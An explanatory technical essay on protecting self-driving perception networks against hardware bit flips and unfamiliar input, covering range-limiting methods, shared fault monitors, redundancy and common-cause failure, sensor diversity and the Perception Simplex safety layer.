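Detectors of unfamiliar input rely on the computer calculating the network's activations correctly. A flipped bit can corrupt those activations, and engineers have developed separate protections against this. Many of these protections, like several detectors of unfamiliar input, check for values outside the range seen in training. One monitor for both problems would save computing time in the car, provided that hardware faults and unfamiliar input affect the network in similar enough ways.

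### What one flipped bit does

Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit s gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction m between 0 and 1:

value = (−1)ˢ · (1 + m) · 2^(e − 127).

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits changes the exponent to 254 and the weight to 2^127, a much larger change than any other flip would cause.

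| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Some bit flips produce infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for an invalid result, and software can easily check for both. Silent data corruption is harder to notice because the network returns a wrong result in the usual format. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) found in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* that only about 1–3% of random bit flips caused silent data corruption, because only flips in the high exponent bits change a value drastically.

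Harmful bit flips are rare but can be serious. In an example from *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020), one flip changed a network's steering angle from 157° to −46°. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues measured how often such errors caused crashes in a driving simulator. They flipped two bits in a single weight, because error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but only detect two. Learning by Cheating, a self-driving research system, never crashed without faults. It crashed in 5.9% of runs when the researchers picked the weight at random, and in 14% when they picked from the 50 weights that mattered most to its accuracy.

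They also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for more than 250 car models. Random bit flips led to a crash in only 0.1% of runs, largely because OpenPilot handed control back to the driver in 21% of runs. A driverless car can't do this, so it needs another form of protection.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

Chen and colleagues' method, Ranger, limits activations to the range they had in training. Developers run a random 20% of the training images through the network and record the lowest value l and highest value u in each activation layer. In the car, Ranger replaces each activation h with

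h′ = min(max(h, l), u).

The method relies on the network's tolerance of small errors. A fault usually causes a large error in the output only if it causes a large error where it occurs, so reducing an enormous value to the normal maximum often makes the fault harmless. The network can then give the right answer without repeating the calculation.

Ranger also has to protect some of the steps between activation layers. Suppose one layer's activations never exceeded 10 in training and the next layer's never exceeded 1,000. A pooling step between them keeps the largest value in each small area. It should output 2, but a flipped bit adds 1,024. If Ranger limited only the activation layers, the next limit would reduce 1,026 only to 1,000. Since pooling cannot produce a value larger than its inputs, Ranger applies the limit of 10 to the pooling step as well.

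Chen and colleagues flipped bits in the results of calculations inside eight networks. With Ranger, the share of flips that silently changed a network's output fell from 14.9% to 0.4% in the six image classifiers and from 23.8% to 2.5% in the two steering networks. Ranger did not reduce accuracy without faults in any of the eight, and it increased the number of arithmetic operations by 0.5% on average.

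The low overhead matters because a car must process each image within 33 milliseconds, according to an estimate cited by Chen and colleagues, and the object detector YOLOv5 already takes 25.5 of them. Fault protection can therefore add less than 30% to the detector's running time. In their comparison, running three copies of the network corrected every fault but added 200% to the computation. An earlier detector of unusual values caught 99.5% of harmful faults but added 74%, whereas Ranger covered 97%.

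These figures come from only ten images per network. Chen and colleagues also left out faults in the stored weights, which they assumed error-correcting memory protects, and faults in the last layer, where range limits do not help because its values directly determine the output. Schmedding and colleagues tested both kinds of fault in Learning by Cheating. For two harmful weight faults in earlier layers, Ranger reduced the crash rate from 100% to 0%. For two faults in the last two layers, one in each, it left one crash rate at 100% and reduced the other only from 85% to 78%.

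The range limits also depend on the images developers use to set them. Schmedding and colleagues set theirs in cloudy weather, then also tested the car in rain, at sunset and on wet roads. Ranger made the car more resistant to faults in all these conditions, so the limits did not have to match the weather exactly, at least in the simulator.

### Bounded activation functions and duplicate kernels

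Other methods build the limit into the activation function. *FitAct* (2021) explains that lowering the limit makes a network more resistant to faults, but reduces accuracy once the limit starts to cut off normal activations. *FitAct* therefore gives each unit its own limit instead of sharing one across a layer.

Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced ReLUMax, which stores the largest value that each activation function produced during training. In the car, ReLUMax sets any larger value to zero, whereas Ranger would lower it to the stored maximum. They tested ReLUMax on DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, using street scenes from Cityscapes. To imitate damage seen in neutron beam experiments, they multiplied whole rows, columns or blocks of activations by random values. They called the corruption critical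 if at least 1% of pixels changed class, or if a class appeared or vanished.

The table compares ReLUMax with two other protections. ReLU6 caps every activation at 6, and AMMS uses statistics collected after training to find suspicious values and set them to zero.

| Protection | IoU without faults | IoU with faults | Critical corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 51.6% | 23.1% |
| ReLU6 | 71.7% | 55.1% | 23.1% |
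| AMMS | 72.5% | 68.0% | 17.3% |
| ReLUMax | 72.5% | 70.1% | 13.0% |

ReLUMax restored most of the lost accuracy without slowing the network, but about one fault in eight was still critical. In the worst example, the network with AMMS missed every person in the scene, while the one with ReLUMax still located them.

Setting large values to zero may be riskier on unfamiliar roads. When Chen and colleagues tried it on VGG16, an image classifier, it caused the network to misclassify three of five images. Only 5 of 50,000 validation images exceeded the network's limits, so if these were the same five, the loss in overall accuracy was negligible. An unfamiliar scene might exceed the limits more often, and ReLUMax would then set the strongest activations to zero even though the hardware was working correctly. Iurada and colleagues did not test this.

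One test measured how well the network's uncertainty, calculated as softmax entropy, identified its mistakes. The score is 0% if discarding the most uncertain predictions works no better than discarding at random, and 100% if it removes all the mistakes first. Under faults, ReLUMax raised the score from 1.2% to 8.3%, the best result in the comparison, but entropy was still a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

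A smooth function with an upper limit, such as the sigmoid, can replace ReLU. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that, under bit flips, two sigmoid-based segmentation networks had error rates of 7.8% and 10.9%, against 28.2% for the ReLU version. But the ReLU network was the easiest to compress, with 99% of its parameters removed, which is useful for a small computer in a car.

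In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues protect the network by duplicating its most important kernels, the small grids of weights that scan an image for patterns. One ranking of importance uses the sum of the absolute weights in each kernel, and another uses an estimate of how strongly the kernel's output affects the training loss. The network can then average each kernel with its copy before using it, or run both and average their results. Averaging the results also reduces errors that arise during the calculation, but it takes longer.

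The method was tested on a thermal-camera detector for road users, with 1% of the weights and 1% of the activations set to zero. Accuracy is the detector's average precision (AP), averaged over eight classes.

| Version | Accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| No faults, no copies | 0.49 | 119 |
| Faults, no copies | 0.26 | 119 |
| Faults, half the kernels copied, weights averaged | 0.36 | 100 |
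| Faults, half the kernels copied, results averaged | 0.37 | 69 |

Copying half the kernels recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested only values stuck at zero, which averaging handles well. If a weight of 0.5 becomes zero, averaging it with its copy gives 0.25. If it becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the average is still 8.5 × 10³⁷. The researchers expect the method to extend to other errors, but correcting a bit flip that produces such a large value would also need a range limit or a rule for choosing between the copies.

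### The same cap for two purposes

Ranger's upper limit is almost the same operation as ReAct, which caps large activations to make unfamiliar input easier to detect. The two differ in where they apply the cap and how low they set it.

| | Ranger | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair a result after a hardware fault | Separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images |
| Place | Activation layers and some steps after them | Penultimate layer |
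| Usual cap | Highest value in the training sample | Value that 90% of familiar activations stay below |
| Effect on ordinary images | Almost none | Changes about one activation in ten |

In Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50, the cap was 1.00 at the 90th percentile and 2.25 at the 99th. An unfamiliar photograph that produced an activation of 2 would exceed ReAct's 90th-percentile cap but not Ranger's, which is at least as high as the 99th percentile. An activation of 10³⁰ caused by a bit flip would exceed both. Ranger's limits are therefore too loose to detect much unfamiliar input, although they work well against large hardware errors.

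Lowering Ranger's limits to ReAct's level would make normal driving less accurate. When Chen and colleagues set the limits at the 98th percentile in a steering network, the average error without faults rose from 2.7° to 4.9°. ReAct avoids this problem if it caps activations only when computing the score used to detect unfamiliar input, but a flipped bit would then still corrupt the network's output.

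The two methods also suit different layers. Sun and colleagues found that ReAct works best in the penultimate layer, because early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share. Range limits are especially useful in the early layers, because an error there can spread through many later layers. A shared monitor must therefore measure more than one part of the network and detect small changes as well as enormous ones.

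### A shared monitor, step by step

FACER, which Schorn and Gauerhof published in 2020, was an early attempt at a general monitor for abnormal operation. According to Geissler and colleagues, it traces the network's feature maps (the grid of activations each kernel produces as it scans the image) and passes the result to a second neural network, which decides whether something is wrong. They criticise this design because a person cannot follow the second network's decision and because storing the traces takes time.

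A harmful memory fault changes a few activations by a large amount, which they call a peak shift, while noise or blur in the image changes many activations slightly, which they call a bulk shift. To detect both, their own monitor sums the activations in each feature map, sorts the sums within each layer, and keeps eleven markers: the lowest sum, the highest, and the nine values that divide the sorted list into tenths.

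Before the car enters service, developers record the lowest and highest values of every marker on fault-free training images. Suppose a layer has eleven feature maps with sums of 10, 20 and so on up to 110. In the invented example below, noise adds 8 to every sum, while a bit flip raises the largest sum to 10³⁰.

| Marker | Normal range | Ordinary image | Noisy image | Bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
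| Middle value | 55 to 65 | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 92 to 106 | 100 | 108 | 100 |
| Highest value | 100 to 125 | 110 | 118 | 10³⁰ |

A monitor that checked only the highest value would miss the noise, and one that checked only the middle would miss the bit flip. The next step converts each marker q into a number between 0 and 1. If q is at or above its recorded minimum, the formula is

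a = ½ · [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)],

where q_max is the top of the normal range. Below the minimum, the formula uses (q_min − q) / |q_min| instead. A result above ½ means that the marker is outside its normal range. The noisy image's middle value gives 0.52 and the bit flip's highest value gives 1.

A decision tree then classifies the image through a series of checks, each comparing one of these numbers with a threshold. It learns the checks from examples of normal operation, memory faults, noise, blur and low contrast. Engineers can read the tree to see which marker caused an alarm.

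Geissler and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers and on three object detectors trained on either everyday photographs or the KITTI driving images. A fault counted only if it silently changed the result, which for an object detector meant more missed or false objects. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of harmful faults detected) for the detectors trained on KITTI. After training the full monitor, the researchers looked for the smallest set of markers that kept at least 95% of its performance.

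| Object detector | Full monitor: markers / layers | Precision / recall | Small monitor: markers / layers | Precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 825 / 75 | 97.4% / 99.2% | 3 / 2 | 92.0% / 96.8% |
| SSD | 429 / 39 | 96.2% / 98.6% | 2 / 2 | 92.1% / 98.2% |
| RetinaNet | 781 / 71 | 97.5% / 98.7% | 2 / 2 | 95.9% / 98.9% |

Monitoring two layers was enough for all three detectors. The best of these small monitors had about 96% precision and 98% recall, while YOLOv3's monitor had twice as many false alarms per hundred alarms. One monitored layer usually has to be near the end of the network, since the monitor would otherwise miss faults in the last layers. The other works best in the first half, where it helps to separate input faults from memory faults.

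The small monitors added 0.3% to 1.6% to the object detectors' running time, an increase that is unlikely to be an obstacle in a car. They added more to the classifiers' running time, 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, because these smaller networks need less computation for each image.

### How far the results apply to unfamiliar scenes

All the input faults in this test were noise, blur or reduced contrast, which are forms of covariate shift. None was a new kind of object. Like Sämann and Gross's reconstruction score, the method combines values from the whole image, so it may miss small objects. An overturned lorry would change the sums more than a small object would, but so would an ordinary lorry at close range.

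The decision tree also trained on the same types of fault it was later tested on. The researchers did not, for example, leave blur out of the training and check whether the tree recognised it as abnormal. The results therefore show that the monitor can recognise known kinds of damage in new images, which is easier than recognising a kind that was absent from its training.

Faults were also far more common than they would be in a car. The data contained about two faulty cases for each normal one, partly because the researchers added rounds of bit flips in only the three highest exponent bits. With rarer faults, the same monitor would have much lower precision. Even in this data, its most frequent mistake was a false alarm for noise.

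Gauerhof's thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), presents FACER as a detector of different types of noise and uses a separate method, ReverseVAE, for inputs outside the training distribution. FACER is therefore narrower than the phrase "universal framework" in its title suggests.

Newer work still does not catch both hardware faults and unfamiliar input. *EPSILON* (2025) records statistics for each layer of a fault-free network, such as how many weights are zero, then looks for deviations while the network is running. Each layer's alarm threshold depends on how important the layer is. This can reveal damage to the weights, but an unfamiliar scene leaves the weights unchanged.

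*TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware circuit that comes closer to a shared monitor. The circuit tracks a few measures of the network's behaviour and raises a flag without altering the calculation. The paper reports that it is effective against faults that change the network's behaviour but limited at detecting out-of-distribution input.

### Using open-set scores to find hardware faults

In *Open-Set Recognition* (2022), Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues at the technical universities of Turin and Milan tested whether scores designed to detect unfamiliar input can also reveal hardware faults. Their simplest detector raises an alarm when the network's largest logit is below a threshold. It adds one comparison per image and requires no retraining or access to the inside of the network.

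They tested four scores on ResNet-20, a small classifier with 268,346 weights. To simulate permanent memory damage, they fixed one bit of a weight at 0 or 1. Testing every fault would have taken more than 17 million experiments, so they drew a random sample of 16,609. They called a fault critical if it changed the predicted label of an image. The table gives the share of critical faults detected at two false-alarm rates, for CIFAR-10's small photographs and SVHN's house numbers. OpenMax compares the logits with their average for each class and adds an "unknown" class.

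| Score | AUROC, photographs / house numbers | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.93 / 0.91 | 34% / 19% | 73% / 70% |
| Energy | 0.93 / 0.90 | 33% / 16% | 70% / 65% |
| OpenMax | 0.85 / 0.91 | 2% / 13% | 39% / 68% |
| ODIN | 0.95 / 0.95 | 21% / 28% | 86% / 85% |

The AUROC values look good, but a car needs a low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a camera that takes 30 images per second would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds, and the largest logit still missed at least two-thirds of the critical faults. Catching all of them on the house numbers would have meant raising an alarm on 98% of the harmless cases. ODIN did better at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it more than triples the computation. Gavarini and colleagues concede that running the network three times could give better results for the same amount of computation.

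The experiment shows that hardware faults and unfamiliar input can affect the logits in similar ways. A single alarm could therefore cover both, but it would not identify the cause. The threshold also flags only low scores, so a fault that made one logit much too large would look like an unusually confident answer and go undetected.

### When a fault makes unfamiliar input look familiar

In *ProGIP*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Joshi (2024) found that hardware faults can affect the detector of unfamiliar input itself. Joshi studied ODIN and a version of the Mahalanobis detector, both of which alter the image and run the network a second time. A bit flip can therefore corrupt the label, the alteration or the score.

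In one test with ODIN, familiar images had an average score of 0.10104 and unfamiliar ones 0.10082. The gap is small because ODIN uses a high temperature. A flip in a high-order bit during the second run could push the score close to 1, and the detector would then accept an unfamiliar image as very familiar. The Mahalanobis detector tends to make the opposite error, because huge logits are far from every class. In one case, a flip changed its score to −2.2 × 10¹¹, while normal averages were above −200, so it would reject even a familiar image. For a car, an unnecessary alarm is usually the less dangerous error.

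ProGIP adds two range checks. The first examines the gradient that tells the detector how to alter the image. It has to come before the alteration, which uses only the gradient's sign and so discards any sign of an abnormal size. The second check examines the final score. For ODIN, it divides the scores into three ranges:

- unfamiliar, if S ≤ δ
- familiar, if δ < S ≤ F
- faulty, if S > F.

Here δ is the usual threshold for unfamiliar input, and F is a much higher limit, which Joshi set well above the largest values in training. For the Mahalanobis detector, the faulty range is at the bottom of the scale instead of the top. The software checks for NaN separately, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN returns "false", which might let it through.

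Joshi injected 2.4 million faults into two networks trained on CIFAR-10. In about two million of these runs, the network and detector would have been right without the fault. In those runs, the faults caused 4,318 wrong labels and 5,989 wrong decisions about whether the image was familiar. ProGIP missed 17 of the wrong labels and 111 of the wrong decisions, so it caught 98.8% of the failures. It added 0.8% to the running time and raised no false alarms on correct, fault-free runs.

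For comparison, Joshi changed Ranger to raise an alarm instead of correcting the value. This version caught nearly as many failures but added 151% to the running time, mainly because it also had to check every layer during the gradient calculation. Two well-placed checks therefore worked about as well as checks throughout the network. As in Geissler and colleagues' monitor, most of the possible measurements were unnecessary.

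Joshi criticises earlier combined detectors, including that of Gavarini and colleagues, for treating faults and unfamiliar input as one kind of anomaly. They need different responses. Developers can save an unfamiliar image for retraining, while frequent bit flips may mean that the processor's voltage is too low. ProGIP separates the causes by size, which works for the enormous errors from high-order bits. A smaller hardware error could still shift the score just enough to make a familiar image look unfamiliar, or to hide an unfamiliar one.

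Rollback could help find the cause of a doubtful alarm. If the alarm disappears after the car reloads the weights and processes the image again, a temporary hardware fault probably caused it. If the alarm remains, the scene is the more likely cause, although permanent damage to the chip could produce the same result. The second run adds delay only after an alarm, but it cannot help when a fault has prevented the alarm.

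## Does redundancy help when the situation is new?

Reloading the weights and processing the image again takes time, so engineers of critical machines often run several copies at once. In triple modular redundancy, three computers process the same input, and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. If each computer fails independently with probability p, the chance that two or more fail together is

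3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p at one in a million, this is about three in a trillion.

The formula only holds if the failures are independent. If a cosmic ray corrupts one chip, the other two still work and outvote it. But an overturned lorry appears in the input of all three. Copies with the same weights do the same arithmetic on the same image, so if one misses the lorry, they all do, and they all report an empty lane. Duplicating kernels inside a network, as in FT-DeepNets, has the same limitation.

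Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is not specific to neural networks. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* gives the example of the 2003 blackout in North America, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar. The usual remedy is diversity, which for a car can mean using different networks, sensors or kinds of algorithm.

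### Why separate versions fail together

Software engineers tried diversity long before deep learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the early theory that, if the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in 1986 and found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

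Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown why this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over all inputs and Var the variance. Full independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

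Unfamiliar scenes make the variance large. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that each of two networks fails on 90% of those and on 0.1% of the rest, independently within each group. The table shows the results for a million inputs.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures of each network | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Failures of both together | 810 | 1 | 811 |

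Each network fails on 0.19% of all inputs. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail on 0.00036% of inputs, or about four in a million. Both actually fail on 0.081%, about 225 times as many. The second network corrects almost all of the first network's failures on familiar inputs, but only a tenth of its failures on unfamiliar ones. Even with ten such networks, all ten would fail on about 350 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs.

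The second network is still worth having, since joint failures are less than half as common as failures of one network. Les Hatton similarly argued that N-version programming can be useful without independence. But the example is generous in assuming that the two networks fail independently on unfamiliar inputs. Networks with the same training images and class list probably have many of the same gaps.

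### Disagreement as an alarm

It takes at least three versions to outvote a wrong answer, but two are enough to raise an alarm when they differ. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *DRIVE Labs* (2019) describes how Nvidia combined several methods of finding the centre of the lane. The display showed the predicted path in green when the methods agreed strongly and in red when they disagreed.

In the two-network example, suppose a network can be wrong in only one way, such as drawing no box. The networks then disagree on 180 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and on about 2,000 familiar ones. The alarm misses 82% of the unfamiliar inputs, mostly because both networks make the same mistake. It catches more of them if the networks can make different mistakes. For example, if one network labels the lorry as a building and the other labels it as a bus, both are wrong but the alarm still sounds.

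A deep ensemble applies this idea to probabilities. Developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and average their output probabilities. Entropy can be used to separate two kinds of doubt, the uncertainty within each network and the disagreement between networks. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks. The table shows three invented cases with two networks and two classes, person and car.

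| Probability of "person" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first case, both networks give uncertain predictions, perhaps because the image is blurred. In the second, both predictions are confident but they differ, which can happen when the training data does not determine the answer. In the third, both networks confidently make the same prediction. If the object is a bear, that prediction is wrong, and neither entropy nor disagreement reveals the error.

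Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step. Developers leave it on in the car, run each image through the network several times and measure how much the outputs vary. This saves memory but not time, since 20 runs in sequence would take half a second at YOLOv5's speed. The runs also share one set of weights, which makes them less diverse than separately trained networks.

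The ensemble's poor result in Li and colleagues' lidar test gives little reason to rely on ensembles alone to detect unknown objects.

### How often different networks make the same mistake

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much the errors of seven detectors overlap. They tested every pair and every group of three on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For each image, they divided the number of errors shared by all detectors in the pair or group by the total number of objects and false boxes, then averaged over the images. They did the same for errors made by at least one of those detectors.

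These two figures also set an upper limit on the overlap that independence would predict. For any pair, they add up to the sum of the two individual error rates. Under independence, the expected overlap is the product of those rates. For a fixed sum, that product is greatest when the rates are equal, so the limit is the square of their average.

| Pair of detectors | Shared errors | Most that independence predicts | Ratio |
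|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |

Detectors with different architectures shared fewer errors than those from the same family. Adding YOLOv5n to the two YOLO detectors reduced shared errors only from 14.5% to 13.1%. Shared errors fell to 4.4% with a mixed group of five detectors, compared with an error rate of 19.4% for YOLOv8n alone.

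A low overlap means that some detector is usually right, but the voting rule must still select that detector's output. Nagao and Machida compared three rules, which keep a box if any detector draws it, if at least half do, or if all do. They scored the output by mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the classes. Among groups of up to five detectors in their main test, the best score was 0.609, from four detectors with the "at least half" rule. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, so adding three networks raised mAP by only about 0.02. Requiring all five detectors to agree lowered the score to 0.410. For a car, the "any" rule is the safest against missed objects, but it also keeps every false box.

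They also ran one network on five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre. The shared errors fell from 19.4% to 9.7%, so a small change in viewpoint can let the network detect an object that it misses in another image. Changing the viewpoint would probably help less with an object that the network has never learned. All the images came from one simulated town, and the test did not separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

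### Cameras and lidar

Different sensors can fail for different physical reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of low sun blinding a camera while the radar still measures distances correctly. Failures are no longer independent when the cause lies outside the sensors. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a calibration error can shift objects to the wrong place while each sensor appears to work normally.

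*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of the overlap on real roads. The researchers ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives the share of objects missed. The "if independent" column is the product of the two miss rates.

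| Distance | Camera | Lidar | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Overall, joint misses were about 1.5 times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently. Distance explains part of this excess, because distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But the excess remains within each distance band and is proportionally largest close to the car. Occlusion is a likely reason, since neither sensor can detect an object hidden behind a parked van.

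The miss rates are high partly because the test scored each image separately and counted an object as found only if the predicted box overlapped it enough. A moving car gets many more chances to detect the same object. The sensors also partly complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, which return few lidar points, but only 2.9% of trucks.

All the objects belonged to known classes, so the factor of 1.5 is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. If both detectors use the same class list, using a different sensor does not add the missing classes. The lidar may return hundreds of points from the overturned lorry, but a network trained only on upright vehicles could still miss it.

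### The redundancy that Mobileye describes

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, bases its design on separate sensor channels. *True Redundancy* describes one camera-only channel and one that uses radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings and can drive a development car alone. Mobileye contrasts this with the common approach of merging the sensor data into a single model. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says the car can continue safely if one channel fails.

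Mobileye also states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. It therefore argues that tens of thousands of hours of test data per channel can replace the hundreds of millions that a merged system would need. If each channel fails in one hour in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one hour in 100 million.

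An overlap like the one Cao and colleagues measured would change this only to one in 67 million. If joint failures were 225 times as common as independence predicts, as in the two-network example, the figure would be about one in 440,000. The joint failure rate therefore depends heavily on rare, difficult scenes, though neither factor is an estimate for Mobileye's system. Developers can measure the overlap of common mistakes with modest amounts of data. To measure it for the rare mistakes that cause crashes, they would have to observe joint failures, which could take much of the driving that the calculation is meant to avoid.

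Mobileye also uses different algorithms within each channel. Its cameras find vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulation, which calculates distances from several viewpoints. Triangulation could locate the lorry's roof even if the recognition network did not recognise it.

The channels also need a rule for when they disagree. One option in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* is to brake whenever the camera, radar or lidar signals a need to brake. This protects against a miss by any one sensor, but the car also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. If each sensor triggered one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the car would brake needlessly about once every 333 hours.

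### Perception Simplex

A detector that does not learn from examples cannot fail because of gaps in training data, as the network can. Perception Simplex applies this idea by adapting Simplex, an older design for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a Simplex system as having a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

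In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues let ordinary self-driving software, with its learned detectors, drive the car. A separate safety layer searches the lidar data for obstacles using Depth Clustering, an existing geometric algorithm. The lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles, which produce columns of points. The algorithm starts with the lowest point in each column, which it assumes is on the road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and close to 90° on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats that point and all those above it as an obstacle. It therefore detects the lorry's roof as easily as it would the back of an upright lorry.

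The safety layer then checks whether the learned detector has reported something in the same place. If it has not, and the car might not be able to stop before hitting the obstacle, the safety layer applies the brakes. It needs only the obstacle's distance and the part of the road it blocks. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid a collision without classifying the obstacle, although classification helps the car predict movement and plan a better route.

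Because the algorithm is simple, they could prove which obstacles it finds. At distance x, it detects any obstacle whose height is at least

kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For a given minimum height, this yields a maximum detection distance. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a stopping distance D. If the car reacts after L seconds and then slows down at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of vL + v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. Setting this equal to D gives the highest safe speed:

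v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

Below this speed, if the learned detector misses a stationary obstacle of at least the minimum height, the safety layer guarantees that the car will not hit it. In the simulated car, with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The delay is too optimistic, since the slowest measured processing times for the safety layer add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that value lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

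Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison with human-drawn boxes counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. In 153 cases, the human-drawn box was inaccurate, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. The result is impressive, but the labelled obstacles were mostly ordinary road users, and the system's developers made the final judgements.

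They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and distances. In a third of them, they removed the vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, Perception Simplex then collided only when a car that braked fully from the first moment would have collided too. Above the limit, it collided more often than that car.

### What the guarantee leaves out

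The guarantee depends on clear lidar returns. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the sensor's range falls to a tenth of normal in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 10 metres in haze, where their formula gives a safe speed of about 44 km/h, and to 1 metre in dense fog, where it gives about 13 km/h. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that group points and filter out noise.

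The guarantee does not cover obstacles that move towards the car or across its path, and these include most of the pedestrians and animals a car has to avoid. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned detector misses it, the safety layer brakes, which may prevent the collision or at least reduce the speed of impact. Once the learned detector reports the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the safety layer cannot determine which is better.

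It detects that something is there but does not identify the object or its meaning. A plastic sheet standing upright in the wind could stop the car as a wall would, while a hole in the road or a low object may not meet the height condition. It also cannot interpret a police officer's signals or handle other scenes in which the car detects every object but misinterprets the situation.

Needless braking is another drawback. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests a version that also receives lane positions from the learned software. This version brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The table shows results from ten simulated runs per design and scenario, in which the learned driver always missed the obstacle.

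| Design | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 100% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0% | 70% |

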